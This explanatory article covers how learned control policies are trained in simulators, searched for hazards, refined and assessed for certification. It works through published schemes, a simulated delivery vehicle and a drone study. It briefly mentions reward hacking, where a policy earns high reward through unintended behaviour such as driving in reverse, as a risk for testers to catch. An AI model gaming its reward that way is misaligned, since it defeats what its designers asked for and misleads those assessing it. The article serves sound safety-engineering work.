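# Simulation-based safety assurance of learned control policies, from training to certification evidence

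## What the process is and why it exists

Simulation-based safety assurance is a staged way of gathering evidence that a learned control policy is safe before anyone relies on it in a real machine. A control policy is the rule that maps what a controller observes to the action it takes, such as how much rudder to apply for a given heading error. Engineers traditionally write these rules themselves. A learned policy, usually a neural network, is instead developed through trial and error, and nobody writes down the rule it follows. Developers train the policy in a simulator, search the simulator for situations where it is unsafe, retrain it on what they find and measure the result against safety criteria. They then submit the evidence to whoever has to approve the system, such as an aviation regulator.

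Learned controllers are already flying fighter aircraft in trials. In July DARPA (2026), the US defence research agency, reported flight tests in which an AI agent controls a modified F-16, and Halldale's *AI Agent Flies Fighter in Combat Trials* describes simulation-trained agents flying the Gripen E in trials of combat beyond visual range. According to *DEPLOY-RL* (2026), a paper on certifying policies for industrial plants, however, learned policies often beat classical controllers in simulation but rarely reach production in safety-critical processes, because there is no principled way to determine with statistical guarantees whether a given policy is safe to deploy.

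### Policy, reward and simulator

Reinforcement learning is the usual method of training such a policy, and it works as a loop. At each time step the policy receives the state of the system (position, speed, distance to the nearest obstacle), chooses an action, and gets back a new state and a number, the reward. Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025), in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, who set out the AMLAS-RL assurance procedure, write a policy as π : S → Dist(A). For every state in the set S, it gives a probability distribution over the possible actions A. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected total of discounted rewards, which Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026), in *RL-STPA*, express as

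$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t \;\middle|\; \pi\right]$$

Here r<sub>t</sub> is the reward at step t, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as the same reward now, and a reward 500 steps away counts less than 1% as much.

The E in the formula stands for an average over all the runs the policy might produce, so a policy can score well despite rare disasters. Suppose a cautious policy earns 100 points on every run. A faster one earns 105 points on 999 runs out of 1,000 and crashes on the remaining one, for a penalty of 1,000. The faster policy averages 103.9, so training favours it. The developers would have to raise the penalty to about 4,900 for training to favour the cautious policy, and the method gives no indication that they should. A related problem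 is reward hacking, in which the policy earns a high reward through behaviour its designers never wanted.

Learning by trial and error takes a great many attempts, and most of the early ones fail. The drone policy in the *RL-STPA* study took 20 million time steps to train. Training on the real system therefore requires special methods for avoiding failure, whereas training in a simulator confines the hazards to a virtual environment (*SMC-ES*, 2026). It also saves time and money. However, everything the policy experiences during training comes from the simulator. If the same simulator is then used for testing, an error in its model of wind or tyre grip will distort the training, and the tests will not detect it.

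### What certifiers expect, and why a network cannot supply it

Certification of ordinary control software depends on a chain of documents. In aviation, the governing standard is DO-178C. It grades software from level A to level E by the worst effect a malfunction could have on the aircraft, and the grade determines which objectives the developer must satisfy. *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), written for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), reconstructs the argument that the standard leaves implicit. At level D, the lowest with any objectives, the argument has two main premises. The first is that the software's high-level requirements faithfully refine what the aircraft system needs from it, with a trace between the two. The second is that the finished program satisfies those requirements on the computer it will run on, with test cases, test results and trace data as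 evidence. From level C upwards, developers also need low-level requirements, which Electronic Design's *George Romanski of Verocel Explains DO-178C Certification for Airborne Equipment* describes as detailed enough for programmers to write the software directly from them.

Holloway and Graydon observe that DO-178C relies on a separate safety process to get the system requirements right; after that, the software counts as safe because it is correct. A safety case makes this kind of reasoning explicit. Holloway and Graydon quote the common definition of a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", that a system is safe for a given application in a given operating environment. They deliberately omit the definition's adjectives ("compelling, comprehensible and valid") because an argument can lack these qualities and still be a safety case.

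A neural network breaks the lower half of the chain. The code that runs it is short and performs the same kind of arithmetic on every input. The weights, thousands or millions of numbers produced by training, determine the behaviour, so no line of code corresponds to a requirement such as "keep 150 metres from other traffic". The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* says that for learned systems "those links are broken": a designer can neither derive requirements that describe the network directly nor trace its weights to the higher-level requirements.

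The usual check on whether testing is thorough fails for neural networks too. With ordinary software, engineers measure coverage, the share of the program that their tests have exercised. A branch that no test reaches points to a missing test, a missing requirement or stray code. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer note that every input exercises all of a network's neurons to some degree, so one test case can yield 100% coverage. They work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, which would have to produce the certification evidence.

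A frozen network that makes no random draws returns the same output for the same input every time, so its tests are repeatable. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) argues that repeatable testing fails for machine-learning systems because their output is non-deterministic by design, but this is true only of systems that keep learning in service or draw their actions at random. The FAA calls systems that keep learning "learning" AI and frozen ones "learned" AI, and it regards assurance of learning AI as a research topic. The staged process applies to frozen policies. Each test of a frozen policy proves less than a test of written code would, because no written rule connects the tested input to nearby inputs.

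Examiners can mark an image classifier answer by answer, but a controller's single action is seldom right or wrong in itself. Hard braking, for example, is sensible behind a stopped lorry but dangerous when another lorry is following too closely. Each action also changes what the policy observes next. Imrie and colleagues conclude that analysts have to judge sequences of steps, and that the safety requirements for the policy will therefore overlap with those for the whole system. Senczyszyn and colleagues point out that a conventional controller has separate modules for perception, path planning and motor control, which engineers can verify one at a time. A policy that goes straight from observation to action has no such modules, so engineers cannot verify it in parts.

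Standards for this process are late. The work list of EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the European aviation group for AI standards, shows the general machine-learning standard, ED-324, still in draft in December 2026. A separate analysis of what ED-324 lacks for reinforcement learning is not due until June 2027.

### Where the concern began

*What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?* (Bragg and Habli, 2018) is an early statement of the problem. Bragg and Habli wrote that established safety engineering predicts how a system can fail and constrains it at design time. This requires the system to be predictable, but the decisions of a system that learns may change. They sketched a safety case in which four claims support the top claim that the system is acceptably safe: the system is in a safe configuration; it can reconfigure itself safely as it learns; if it can't, it can move safely into a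 fail-safe state; and that state is itself safe.

They left others to provide evidence for these claims and listed seven open problems: whose values the system should embody, whether its benefits justify the risk, how to balance cost and reward, what a monitor should watch for, how far to constrain learning, when to fail safe, and whether the system could keep its own safety case up to date.

Bragg and Habli turned to simulation because of a problem with constraints. A system that is never allowed to make mistakes may never learn what counts as one, and strict limits can lock in the designers' own idea of safety, which may be too pessimistic. They suggested a "safe learning environment", a simulation in which mistakes harm nobody, and immediately warned about the gap between simulated and actual environments. Their proposal is an outline that they did not test experimentally, and most of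 it concerns systems that keep learning in use. Freezing the policy removes the need for the claim about safe reconfiguration. It is still necessary to show that the one configuration that goes into service is safe, and the staged process is an attempt to find evidence for that.

### The stages

Before training begins, someone has to define the operating domain, which is the range of conditions in which the system will operate and its makers claim it is safe. They also have to list the hazards (states that can lead to harm in bad enough conditions) and turn them into testable safety requirements. The rest of the work has five stages.

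| Stage | What goes in | What comes out | What sends the work back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Safety requirements, operating domain, simulator, reward | A candidate policy and a record of how the developers made it | No candidate meets the requirements in the developers' own tests |
| Search for hazards | The candidate, the list of hazards, the disturbances that testers may vary | Runs that break a safety requirement, and the conditions behind them | A failure that could not happen physically: the simulator needs repair |
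| Refinement | The realistic failures | A retrained policy, or a narrower operating domain | Every retrained policy returns to the search |
| Performance analysis | The frozen policy, held-out tests, numerical pass marks | Estimated failure probabilities and a verdict on each requirement | A missed requirement |
| Certification evidence | All earlier results, plus tests of the integrated system | A safety case for a stated use | A gap in the argument, a failure in integration, a new use |

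The search for hazards and the performance analysis are easy to confuse because both involve running the policy many times and watching for failures. In the search, testers choose disturbances (wind, sensor noise, other traffic) that are likely to cause failures. Forty crashes in 1,000 such runs prove that the policy can crash, and under what conditions, but do not mean that it will crash on 4% of its missions. To estimate the crash rate, the performance analysis must use disturbances that occur as often as they do in operation, so a rare and deadly combination may never appear in its runs. Developers need both kinds of run but must not combine their results.

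Refining a policy by retraining it changes weights throughout the network, so a policy that has learned to cope with a crosswind may have lost some other skill. All earlier test results describe the previous version and may no longer hold. Developers who repeatedly retrain on the same tests will also end up with a policy fitted to those tests. To guard against this, the AMLAS-RL procedure has an independent team write the verification plan and withhold it from the developers until they have finished.

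Sometimes the work has to go back further than the previous stage, because more training fixes only some of the problems that leave a requirement unmet. Imrie and colleagues note that the requirement itself may be inadequate, the policy may not be capable enough, or the operating domain may be too broad for anyone to ensure safety across it.

### How published schemes divide the work

Nobody has settled on one set of stages. The table places three published schemes against the same list of tasks.

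| Task | AMLAS-RL | RL-STPA | Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding what safe means | Stages 1 to 3: scoping, safety requirements, data management | Losses, hazards and constraints | Steps 1 to 3: requirements; algorithm and simulator; reward, cost and safety requirements |
| Training | Stage 4: model learning | Baseline training | Step 4 |
| Search for hazards | Stage 5: model verification | Unsafe actions and loss scenarios, subtask by subtask | Step 5: evaluation and validation |
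| Refinement | A return to an earlier stage | Countermeasures, then round again | Countermeasures taken from RL-STPA |
| Performance analysis | Stages 4 and 5 | Success rates under disturbance | Steps 5 and 6 |
| Certification evidence | An argument from every stage; stage 6: deployment | Operating limits | Step 6: qualification; step 7: integration and use |

Three of AMLAS-RL's six stages come before training. In AMLAS, its parent method for supervised learning, the third stage produces datasets. A policy generates its own data by acting, so there is no finished dataset to inspect in advance. AMLAS-RL's third stage instead produces one plan each for training, the developers' internal tests and verification. Refinement is not a separate stage. When the small wheeled vehicle in the worked example fails its targeted tests, the work returns to stage 3.

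RL-STPA centres on refinement. It adapts System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a hazard analysis that treats accidents as failures of control, into a loop of four steps: dividing the mission into subtasks, finding unsafe actions, disturbing the simulation to see when they occur, and changing the training. The loop ends when the evaluation results meet all the safety criteria. Because the same sort of disturbance test is used both to prompt retraining and to determine when to stop, passing it is weaker evidence than passing a held-out test.

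The same group developed the Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process with US Army funding for work on armaments systems. In *Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process (RLQP)*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2025) arrange seven steps as a V-model, a systems engineering diagram with definition steps down one arm and checking steps up the other. The process uses RL-STPA for hazard analysis. Two loops surround the V. In one, developers repeat the work for every candidate algorithm, and in the other, use in the field generates new requirements. The presentation labels step 6 "Trained Agent Comparison and Qualification" in one diagram and "Trained Agent Approval" in another. Comparing agents and approving one are different decisions, because the best of five candidates may still be unsafe. Choosing by test score also favours candidates that were lucky in the tests.

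SAFE-RL, also from 2025, is organized as a hierarchy rather than a timeline. Safety goals are at the top, with questions about risk beneath them, and then the mechanisms that provide evidence and make safety decisions traceable. This order may be more useful to an assessor who arrives at the end of a project than to a developer at the start.

A policy can pass every stage of any of these schemes even though most of the evidence comes from a simulator. Senczyszyn and colleagues say that RL-STPA cannot guarantee to find every loss scenario and that it assumes a faithful simulation. Imrie and colleagues leave the physical robot to future work. *DEPLOY-RL*, which addresses the approval decision, reports a 4.4% rate of wrong clearances, against 8.6% for the best competing method, but both figures come from simulated plants. An approving authority has to decide about a real aircraft, vehicle or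 ship, so it needs to know whether passing every stage shows that the real system is safe enough.

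## One small example followed from requirement to verdict

Imrie and colleagues demonstrate AMLAS-RL on a delivery vehicle that exists only in simulation, and the task is small enough for readers to check almost every number. Developers of real systems may well encounter the parent method, AMLAS, because the UK's Military Aviation Authority lists it among the guidance that applicants can consider for certified air systems (MAA, 2025).

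The vehicle must carry goods to a goal, and it steers by turning its two wheels at different speeds. There are eight unsafe zones around it, which can harm the goods if the vehicle lingers in them, and one obstacle, which ends the mission if the vehicle hits it. Every object starts in a random position. The vehicle has 250 units of energy and uses one per timestep whatever it does, so it has 250 timesteps to reach the goal.

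### Three requirements

Stage 1 sets requirements for the system without reference to any technology. Domain knowledge supplies a minimum success rate of 60%. The analysts also carry out a HAZOP, a structured review of how an operation could deviate from what its designers intended. They find that about 20 timesteps in unsafe zones, added up over a mission, put the goods at substantial risk. Collisions matter because staff have to retrieve the damaged vehicle, which endangers them. Three requirements follow:

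- The vehicle reaches the goal with energy left, with a probability of at least 0.6.
- It spends no more than 20 timesteps in unsafe zones.
- It collides with the obstacle on at most 10% of missions.

The success requirement looks more like a performance target than a safety one, but without it a vehicle that never moved could pass.

The published wording is less precise than this list. The collision requirement rules out a collision "on any mission with probability of 0.1", and only a later formula shows that 0.1 is the maximum allowed probability. The zone requirement omits the HAZOP's point that the time is cumulative, so a vehicle that visits three zones for 15 timesteps each passes if the zones are counted separately but fails if the times are added together. The zone requirement also doesn't specify a probability, so a single mission with 21 timesteps in the zones violates it.

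Stage 2 normally translates system requirements into terms that suit the learned component, such as an acceptable rate of missed detections for a camera. This policy controls the whole vehicle, so the requirements carry over unchanged. The team still flags the zone and collision limits to the engineers, because both can conflict with heading straight for the goal.

### Three plans and one simulator

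In stage 3 the development team and a separate verification team plan their runs before anyone trains a policy.

| Plan | Runs | Starting positions | When a run ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 500 | Random | Goal, collision or 500 timesteps |
| Internal test | 1,000 | Random | Goal, collision or no energy |
| Verification: general | 500 | Random | Same outcomes |
| Verification: targeted | 250 | Vehicle 0.2 to 0.3 metres from the obstacle | Same outcomes |
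| Verification: data for a formal model | 5,000 | Not specified | Same outcomes |

Training runs may continue past the limit of the energy supply so that the policy explores more. The developers do not see the verification plan. The 250 targeted trials test boundary cases and cases known to cause trouble, as *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) recommends.

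Both teams use the Safety-Gymnasium simulator. Imrie and colleagues say it can capture the vehicle and its surroundings "perfectly", but the vehicle has no physical counterpart to compare it with. The set-up matches a standard task in the simulator's *Goal* documentation, with eight hazards, one "vase" and 48 range readings. According to the *Objects* documentation, each range sensor detects one class of object and ignores the rest, so the obstacle can never hide the goal and the vehicle can never mistake one for the other. Real range sensors also suffer from reflections, which the AMLAS guidance gives as an example of what simulators often handle badly. All 6,750 test runs depend on these idealised sensors.

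### The policy and its reward

In stage 4 the developers train the policy with Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient (DDPG), a method that suits continuous actions such as wheel speeds. It trains two networks together. The critic estimates how much reward will follow from taking a given action in a given state, and the actor learns to choose actions that the critic rates highly. Here the actor takes the 48 range readings and returns two wheel speeds. The reward at each timestep is

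$$R_t = (D_{t-1} - D_t)\,\beta - c_t$$

where D is the distance to the goal, β is a scaling factor and c is a cost. The paper gives the cost as −0.1 inside an unsafe zone and −10 for a collision. Subtracting a negative number adds it, so the printed formula pays the vehicle 10 points for hitting the obstacle.

The error would matter a great deal if it were in the program. Over a whole run, the intermediate distances in the progress terms cancel, leaving β times the total reduction in distance. β is 1 by default in *engine.py*, the main program file of Safety-Gymnasium's predecessor. The standard task fits in a square with sides of 3 metres, so the vehicle could then earn at most about 4.2 points for progress. A policy trained on the printed formula would score higher by ramming the obstacle. The trained vehicle rarely hits it, so the program probably has the correct sign and the formula in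 the paper is a misprint. An assessor would still need to see the code, because the reward is the main record of what the developers asked for.

With the sign corrected, a collision carries the same penalty as 100 timesteps in a zone. However, the reward doesn't include the limit of 20 timesteps, so the 21st timestep incurs the same 0.1 penalty as the first. Training on this reward pushes the average down without enforcing the limit. Constrained training, covered two sections later, handles such limits separately from the reward.

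The training is also short. Five hundred runs of up to 500 timesteps total at most 250,000, compared with 20 million for the drone policy in the *RL-STPA* study. The tasks differ, but the vehicle may just need more training.

### Model checking

The verification team supplements its trials with model checking, which calculates the probability of an event from a mathematical model of the system. The model here is a discrete-time Markov chain, which has a finite set of states and fixed probabilities of moving from each state to the others. These probabilities depend only on the current state.

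When engineers know exactly how the environment behaves, they can combine that knowledge with the policy to obtain the chain, as *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026) describes. The model checker then computes the probability over the whole chain with only a small numerical error, whereas simulation estimates it from a sample of runs.

The vehicle's team has no such exact model. It estimates the chain's probabilities from 5,000 simulated runs and reduces each moment of a run to four quantities:

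$$s_t = (m_t,\; e_t,\; d_{o,t},\; d_{u,t})$$

The reduced state consists of the vehicle's status m (travelling, inside a zone, collided or arrived), its remaining energy e, and its distances from the obstacle and from the unsafe zones. It leaves out the vehicle's heading and its distance from the goal. A vehicle driving towards the obstacle and one driving away from it can therefore share a state, although their chances of a collision differ.

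The formulas contain several slips. In the definition of m, 2 means a collision and 3 means arrival. The properties that the team checks are

$$P[m=2] \ge 0.6 \qquad\text{and}\qquad P[m=3] \le 0.1$$

Taken literally, these formulas require the vehicle to crash on at least 60% of missions and arrive on at most 10%. The policy would fail both. According to the accompanying text, the first formula is meant to check success and the second collisions, so one of the two sets of numbers is the wrong way round. Arrival also requires a distance of exactly zero from the goal, which a vehicle moving in continuous space would almost never achieve. The collision condition treats the vehicle as a single point and is met when that point comes within 0.1 of the obstacle's position. But 0.1 is supposed to represent the size of the obstacle alone, so a vehicle with any width would touch the obstacle sooner.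 If the trials used the same rule, they may have missed some collisions.

Even with correct formulas, the chain adds little to a plain count of the 5,000 runs. Suppose that 40 runs out of 100 pass close to the obstacle, that 10 of those 40 collide, and that no other run does. The chain gives a collision probability of 0.4 × 0.25, or 10%, and counting collisions also gives 10 out of 100. The two answers agree for a chain of any size, as long as its probabilities are simple frequencies from complete runs and it starts from the same mix of states as the runs did. They agree because runs leave every intermediate state exactly as often as they enter it, so the frequencies cancel. Under the same conditions, the chain and the plain count also give the same average time in the zones.

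Imrie and colleagues report that model checking gives a 60.4% probability of success and a 5.8% probability of collision, close to the trial results. This agreement shows that two samples from the same simulator are similar, but it doesn't validate the reduction to four quantities. The AMLAS guidance requires developers to demonstrate that a formal model is valid. The chain would be more useful for questions about the middle of a mission, such as the chance of a collision once the vehicle is 0.3 metres from the obstacle, but the missing heading could distort those answers.

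Other work deals with the loss of detail more carefully. *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) builds its simplified model so that the result is an upper limit on the probability of failure. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) offers no such guarantee, but it compares the chain's safety estimates with simulated runs of the original neural policies and finds that the two differ by at most 0.5 percentage points.

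### What the results establish

The table gives the published results and adds 95% intervals, calculated from the success rates and the numbers of runs. Each interval shows roughly which true success rates are compatible with the result. The interval for the Markov chain is calculated as if its success rate had been counted over 5,000 runs.

| Test | Runs | Reached the goal | 95% interval | Average time in zones | Collisions |
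|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal | 1,000 | 60.2% | 57.2–63.2% | 15.94 | 7.56% |
| General verification | 500 | 60.8% | 56.5–65.1% | 15.51 | 5.4% |
| Targeted verification | 250 | 57.6% | 51.5–63.7% | 23.48 | 7.6% |
| Markov chain | 5,000 | 60.4% | 59.0–61.8% | 17.52 | 5.8% |

The developers conclude from the internal trials that the policy meets its requirements and pass it to the verification team. For the success requirement, they rely on 602 successes where 600 were needed, but a policy with a true success rate of 58% could easily produce the same result. The vehicle would have had to succeed about 630 times for the whole confidence interval to lie above 60%. If its true rate is 60.2%, the developers would need some 230,000 trials to show that it exceeds 60%, and training a better policy would probably be easier.

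The zone results do not establish a pass either, because the developers compare an average with a limit that applies to every mission. If eight missions out of ten spend 5 timesteps in the zones and the other two spend 60, the average is 16, yet a fifth of the missions break the requirement. In principle, three missions in four could exceed 20 timesteps and the average could still be 15.94. The team needs to count the missions over the limit, which its records should allow. It should also explain why the paper gives some of these averages in "units" and others in "timesteps".

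The evidence on collisions is much better. With random starting positions, the 95% intervals for both sets of trials stay below 10%. The internal figure of 7.56% needs correcting, since it would mean 75.6 collisions in 1,000 trials. The verification percentages all correspond to whole numbers of trials, so the internal figure may be a misprint or come from a different number of runs.

A larger problem, which the paper does not mention, is that the vehicle ran out of energy in about 32% of internal trials, more than four times as often as it crashed. Every trial ends in arrival, collision or running out of energy, and arrivals and collisions together account for about 68%. Slow driving is an unlikely explanation, because successful missions finished with an average of 161 units of energy left and so took about 89 of the 250 available timesteps. Vehicles that fail to arrive are probably getting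 stuck or going round in circles. The developers could replay those roughly 320 runs to find out.

### What the targeted trials found

The verification team's 250 trials near the obstacle change the verdict. Imrie and colleagues conclude that the vehicle fails both the success and the zone requirements in this situation, and they advise returning to stage 3 to reconsider all three plans.

The success rate is weak evidence against the policy. The vehicle reached the goal 144 times, six short of the 150 needed, and chance could account for both the shortfall and the difference from the general trials. The requirement also applies to missions as a whole, so a policy can meet it while doing slightly worse from a few difficult starting positions.

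The zone result alone justifies sending the work back. The average of 23.48 is above the limit of 20, so some missions must have exceeded it, though an average below 20 would not have shown that every mission complied. The testers had placed the vehicle where a collision seemed most likely, but the clearest failure they found was of a different requirement. The vehicle may swerve into the zones to avoid the obstacle, though the paper does not investigate this.

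Random trials would have been unlikely to expose this. If the positions were uniform across the 3-metre square, fewer than 2% of missions would start 0.2 to 0.3 metres from the obstacle, or about nine in the 500 general trials. There may have been none, because simulators of this family keep objects apart when they lay out a scene. Safety-Gymnasium's *BaseAgent* documentation gives the vehicle a default clearance of 0.4 metres, and the predecessor's code adds 0.15 for the obstacle, so the two never start less than 0.55 metres apart.

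Imrie and colleagues do not say whether they kept such defaults. If they did, no training run began as close to the obstacle as the targeted trials did, even though the stated operating domain allows objects in any unoccupied position. The developers' own 1,000 trials would have had the same gap. A separate team that chose its own starting positions could find the gap, and fixing it would mean changing the training plan, which is a stage 3 task.

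The vehicle never reaches stage 6, where the team would test the policy as part of a complete delivery. The team would log the sequences of behaviour that lead to crashes or zone entries, and might add a shield that replaces a dangerous action with a predefined safe one. The team would also look for reward hacking, such as a vehicle learning to drive everywhere in reverse, which could be dangerous depending on how it carries the goods. None of the three requirements covers the direction of travel, so such a vehicle could pass every test in stage 5.

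## Turning hazards into requirements a simulator can test

A simulator records positions, speeds, distances and times. A program cannot check a simulated run against "It must not hurt anyone", because that requirement is not stated in those terms. Analysts have to replace it with a condition such as "the drone stays at least 0.25 metres from every obstacle", and justify both the condition and the number. They start by describing where the system will operate.

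### The operating domain as a table

Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, write the operating domain as a table. Each row names an attribute, includes or excludes it, and gives a value or range. The attributes cover scenery, environment (weather and communications) and dynamic elements (other traffic and the system itself). Their example is PYCASX, which uses neural networks to advise pilots on avoiding mid-air collisions. Some of its rows are:

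| Group | Attribute | Status | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Altitude | Included | 10,000 to 66,000 feet |
| Environment | Adverse weather | Excluded | Any |
| Environment | Communication range | Included | At least 20 nautical miles |
| Other aircraft | Maximum density | Included | 0.06 per square nautical mile |
| Other aircraft | Horizontal airspeed | Included | 0 to 600 knots |
| Other aircraft | Vertical rate | Included | −5,000 to 5,000 feet per minute |

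Most rows translate directly into simulator settings. At the maximum density, for example, a circle with a radius of 20 nautical miles contains about 75 aircraft, so the simulator must be able to simulate that many. The weather row needs more work, because "adverse" is too vague for a program to apply to conditions such as light icing. Operators must also keep the system out of excluded conditions or switch it off, so somebody has to be able to detect those conditions.

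The table has two weaknesses. It allows every combination of the listed values, even an aeroplane at 66,000 feet with zero airspeed, so a tester who samples each range independently will waste runs on impossible cases. It also treats any attribute without a row as irrelevant to the system, an assumption that Werner and colleagues say developers must validate later.

Ranges do not show how often each condition occurs, either. In *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, Wiesbrock (2026) gives the example of a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. It scores 94% on a test set of 900 cats and 100 dogs, and 86% when the proportions are reversed. With the actual ratio of cats to dogs in Germany, it would score 90.7%. A drone's success rate also depends on the mix of calm and windy days. Wiesbrock proposes specifying how common each condition is and how conditions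 depend on one another (summer is warmer than winter, for instance), then using an algorithm to calculate the probabilities of the combinations. This also makes impossible combinations rare or absent.

### Looking for deviations

The delivery vehicle's analysts found their hazards with HAZOP, which uses guide words such as "no", "more", "less", "early" and "late". A HAZOP team combines each word with an attribute of the system and asks what would happen. Qi, Ryan Conmy and colleagues (2022), in *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*, apply this to an underwater vehicle that has to find its dock. Combining "no" with "action" describes a vehicle that does nothing while the current pushes it off course, possibly into an unsafe area. One cause is a loss of camera data. Their countermeasures include an acoustic backup and keeping the maximum safe distance when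 the vehicle's situation is uncertain. A simulator can test that distance once someone specifies it as a number.

HAZOP's results depend heavily on the analysts who take part. *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (2016) adds that the number of deviations explodes when analysts go into too much detail. HAZOP also assumes that problems arise only when a system departs from its design intent, but a learned policy can be dangerous even when it does exactly what its reward encouraged.

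### The five steps of STPA

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), the method that RL-STPA adapts, doesn't assume that the intended behaviour is safe, and it covers accidents in which no part has broken. The table shows STPA's five steps using an example adapted from Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018), in which a controller automatically applies an aircraft's wheel brakes.

| Step | What the analysts do | Automatic brakes |
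|---|---|---|
| 1. Define the purpose | List losses, hazards and constraints | Loss: injury. Hazard: the aircraft comes too close to objects on the ground. Constraint: it must keep clear of them |
| 2. Model the control structure | Draw who commands what, and what feedback returns | The crew arm the controller, which commands the brakes and receives wheel speeds |
| 3. Identify unsafe control actions | Ask when a command, or its absence, would lead to a hazard | The controller brakes during a normal take-off |
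| 4. Identify loss scenarios | Ask why that would happen | A faulty signal indicates that the aircraft has landed |
| 5. Derive safety requirements | Write rules to prevent it | The controller shall not brake after the speed at which the crew must commit to take-off |

The handbook itself counts four steps and derives requirements along the way. Senczyszyn and colleagues make that work a fifth step.

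Most of the progress from "must not hurt anyone" to a measurable requirement comes in the first step. A loss, such as an injury, depends partly on things the designers can't control, including where people stand, whereas a hazard is a state of the system that they can control, such as its distance from an obstacle. Leveson and Thomas advise against using the word "unsafe" when describing a hazard, because "the aircraft enters an unsafe state" doesn't specify which state to prevent. The analysts then invert the hazard to get a constraint, so "aircraft violate minimum separation" becomes "aircraft must satisfy minimum separation".

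In step 3, analysts consider four ways in which a command can be unsafe:

- The controller does not give it when it is needed.
- The controller gives it when it causes a hazard.
- The controller gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- The controller stops it too soon or continues it for too long.

In *STPA Introduction*, Thomas (2020) pairs these with templates for requirements, such as "Controller X shall provide command Y within F seconds of G". STPA gives the form of a requirement but not numbers such as F. In the handbook's brake example, the time limit and the minimum deceleration are both "TBD". Engineers have to get them from stopping distances, runway lengths and tests.

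### What changes for an end-to-end policy

The brake controller has a distinct command, "brake", and a record of whether the aircraft has landed. A policy that maps sensor readings directly to motor thrust has nothing similar for analysts to put in the diagram. It issues new thrust values at every time step, and the same values may be part of a climb, a swerve or a landing. Analysts cannot examine every action in every state, because a continuous system has infinitely many of both. They also cannot look inside the network at step 4 to find out whether it had detected a tree.

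Parts of STPA still apply to learned policies. Leveson and Thomas use the method for pilots, whose decision-making analysts also cannot observe directly, although they can interview pilots and read their procedures. Step 1 of STPA does not refer to how the controller works, and Senczyszyn and colleagues keep it unchanged in RL-STPA.

They replace the control diagram with a list of subtasks, mainly the phases of the mission. Further divisions can come from experts or from an analysis of which states produce similar activity in the network. Developers still train the policy on the whole mission but test it on one subtask at a time. In step 3, analysts examine each subtask instead of each command. For example, they ask what happens if the drone fails to avoid an obstacle, swerves when there is none, or swerves too late.

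*RL-STPA* uses the fourth kind of unsafe action, "stopped too soon, applied too long", differently from the handbook. Its drone study lists an avoidance manoeuvre that is too weak under this kind, but the handbook reserves it for errors of duration and puts a command of the wrong strength under "giving it when it causes a hazard". As a result, the study has no entry for a drone that starts to go round a tree and turns back before passing it. Leveson and Thomas call the four kinds provably complete, but analysts get that benefit only if they fill in all four.

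For step 4, RL-STPA uses experiments. Testers disturb the simulation and see which conditions go with failure:

| Disturbance | Range |
|---|---|
| Sensor noise (standard deviation) | 0 to 0.5 |
| Blocked field of view | 0 to 50% |
| Sensor delay | 0 to 5 frames |
| Actuator lag | 0 to 5 time steps |
| Actuator noise (standard deviation) | 0 to 0.5 |
| Wind | 0 to 40 mph |
| Fog density | 0 to 1 |
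| Moving obstacles | No range given |

A full grid with five levels of each disturbance would have 390,625 combinations, and running each one 20 times would require 7.8 million runs. Senczyszyn and colleagues propose sampling the important regions more heavily. Their published results cover five wind levels with a single tree and a cluster of three trees in still air.

### The drone study

The simulated drone is modelled on the Crazyflie 2.0, a palm-sized research quadcopter, and has to deliver a package in a forest. It may fly at up to 15 m/s, must stay at least 0.25 metres from obstacles and must deliver the package within 0.5 metres of the target. The losses are injury, property damage, damage to the drone and failure of the mission. The three hazards are breaking the minimum separation, failing to reach the target and failing to recover from an excessive manoeuvre. Both listed constraints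 concern separation, so the other two hazards have no constraints.

The team trained the policy for 20 million time steps with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning method that limits how much each update can change the policy. It divided the mission into three parts, which were take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and landing, and published results for obstacle avoidance. In each run, the drone starts at a fixed distance from a tree and must reach a point on the other side.

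The last column of the table gives the lowest true success rate compatible with each result at 95% confidence.

| Wind | Successes in 20 runs | Success rate | Lowest compatible rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 100% | 86% |
| 2.25 m/s | 20 | 100% | 86% |
| 4.5 m/s | 19 | 95% | 78% |
| 9 m/s | 11 | 55% | 35% |
| 18 m/s | 8 | 40% | 22% |

A policy with a true success rate of p succeeds 20 times in a row with probability p<sup>20</sup>. For p = 0.86, this is 0.049, or about one chance in twenty. A drone that succeeds 20 times out of 20 could therefore still fail at about one tree in seven.

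The drop between 4.5 and 9 m/s is too large to attribute to chance, since a gap that large would appear less than 1% of the time if wind made no difference. The differences between 100% and 95%, and between 55% and 40%, could easily be chance. The strongest wind exceeds the drone's speed limit. If that limit applies to airspeed, no policy, however well trained, could make progress against an 18 m/s headwind.

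The results of Senczyszyn and colleagues do not support their conclusion that the policy is safe to deploy in conditions close to its training, with obstacles of fixed size and wind of up to 4.5 m/s. A drone that gets past each tree 95% of the time will get past ten in a row only about 60% of the time, if the encounters are independent. In still air, the policy scored 100% even though it broke the 0.25-metre minimum separation, because a run counted as a success if the drone reached the other side. They write that this "does not lead to a loss scenario", but in STPA breaking the minimum separation is itself the hazard, whether or not the drone then hits anything.

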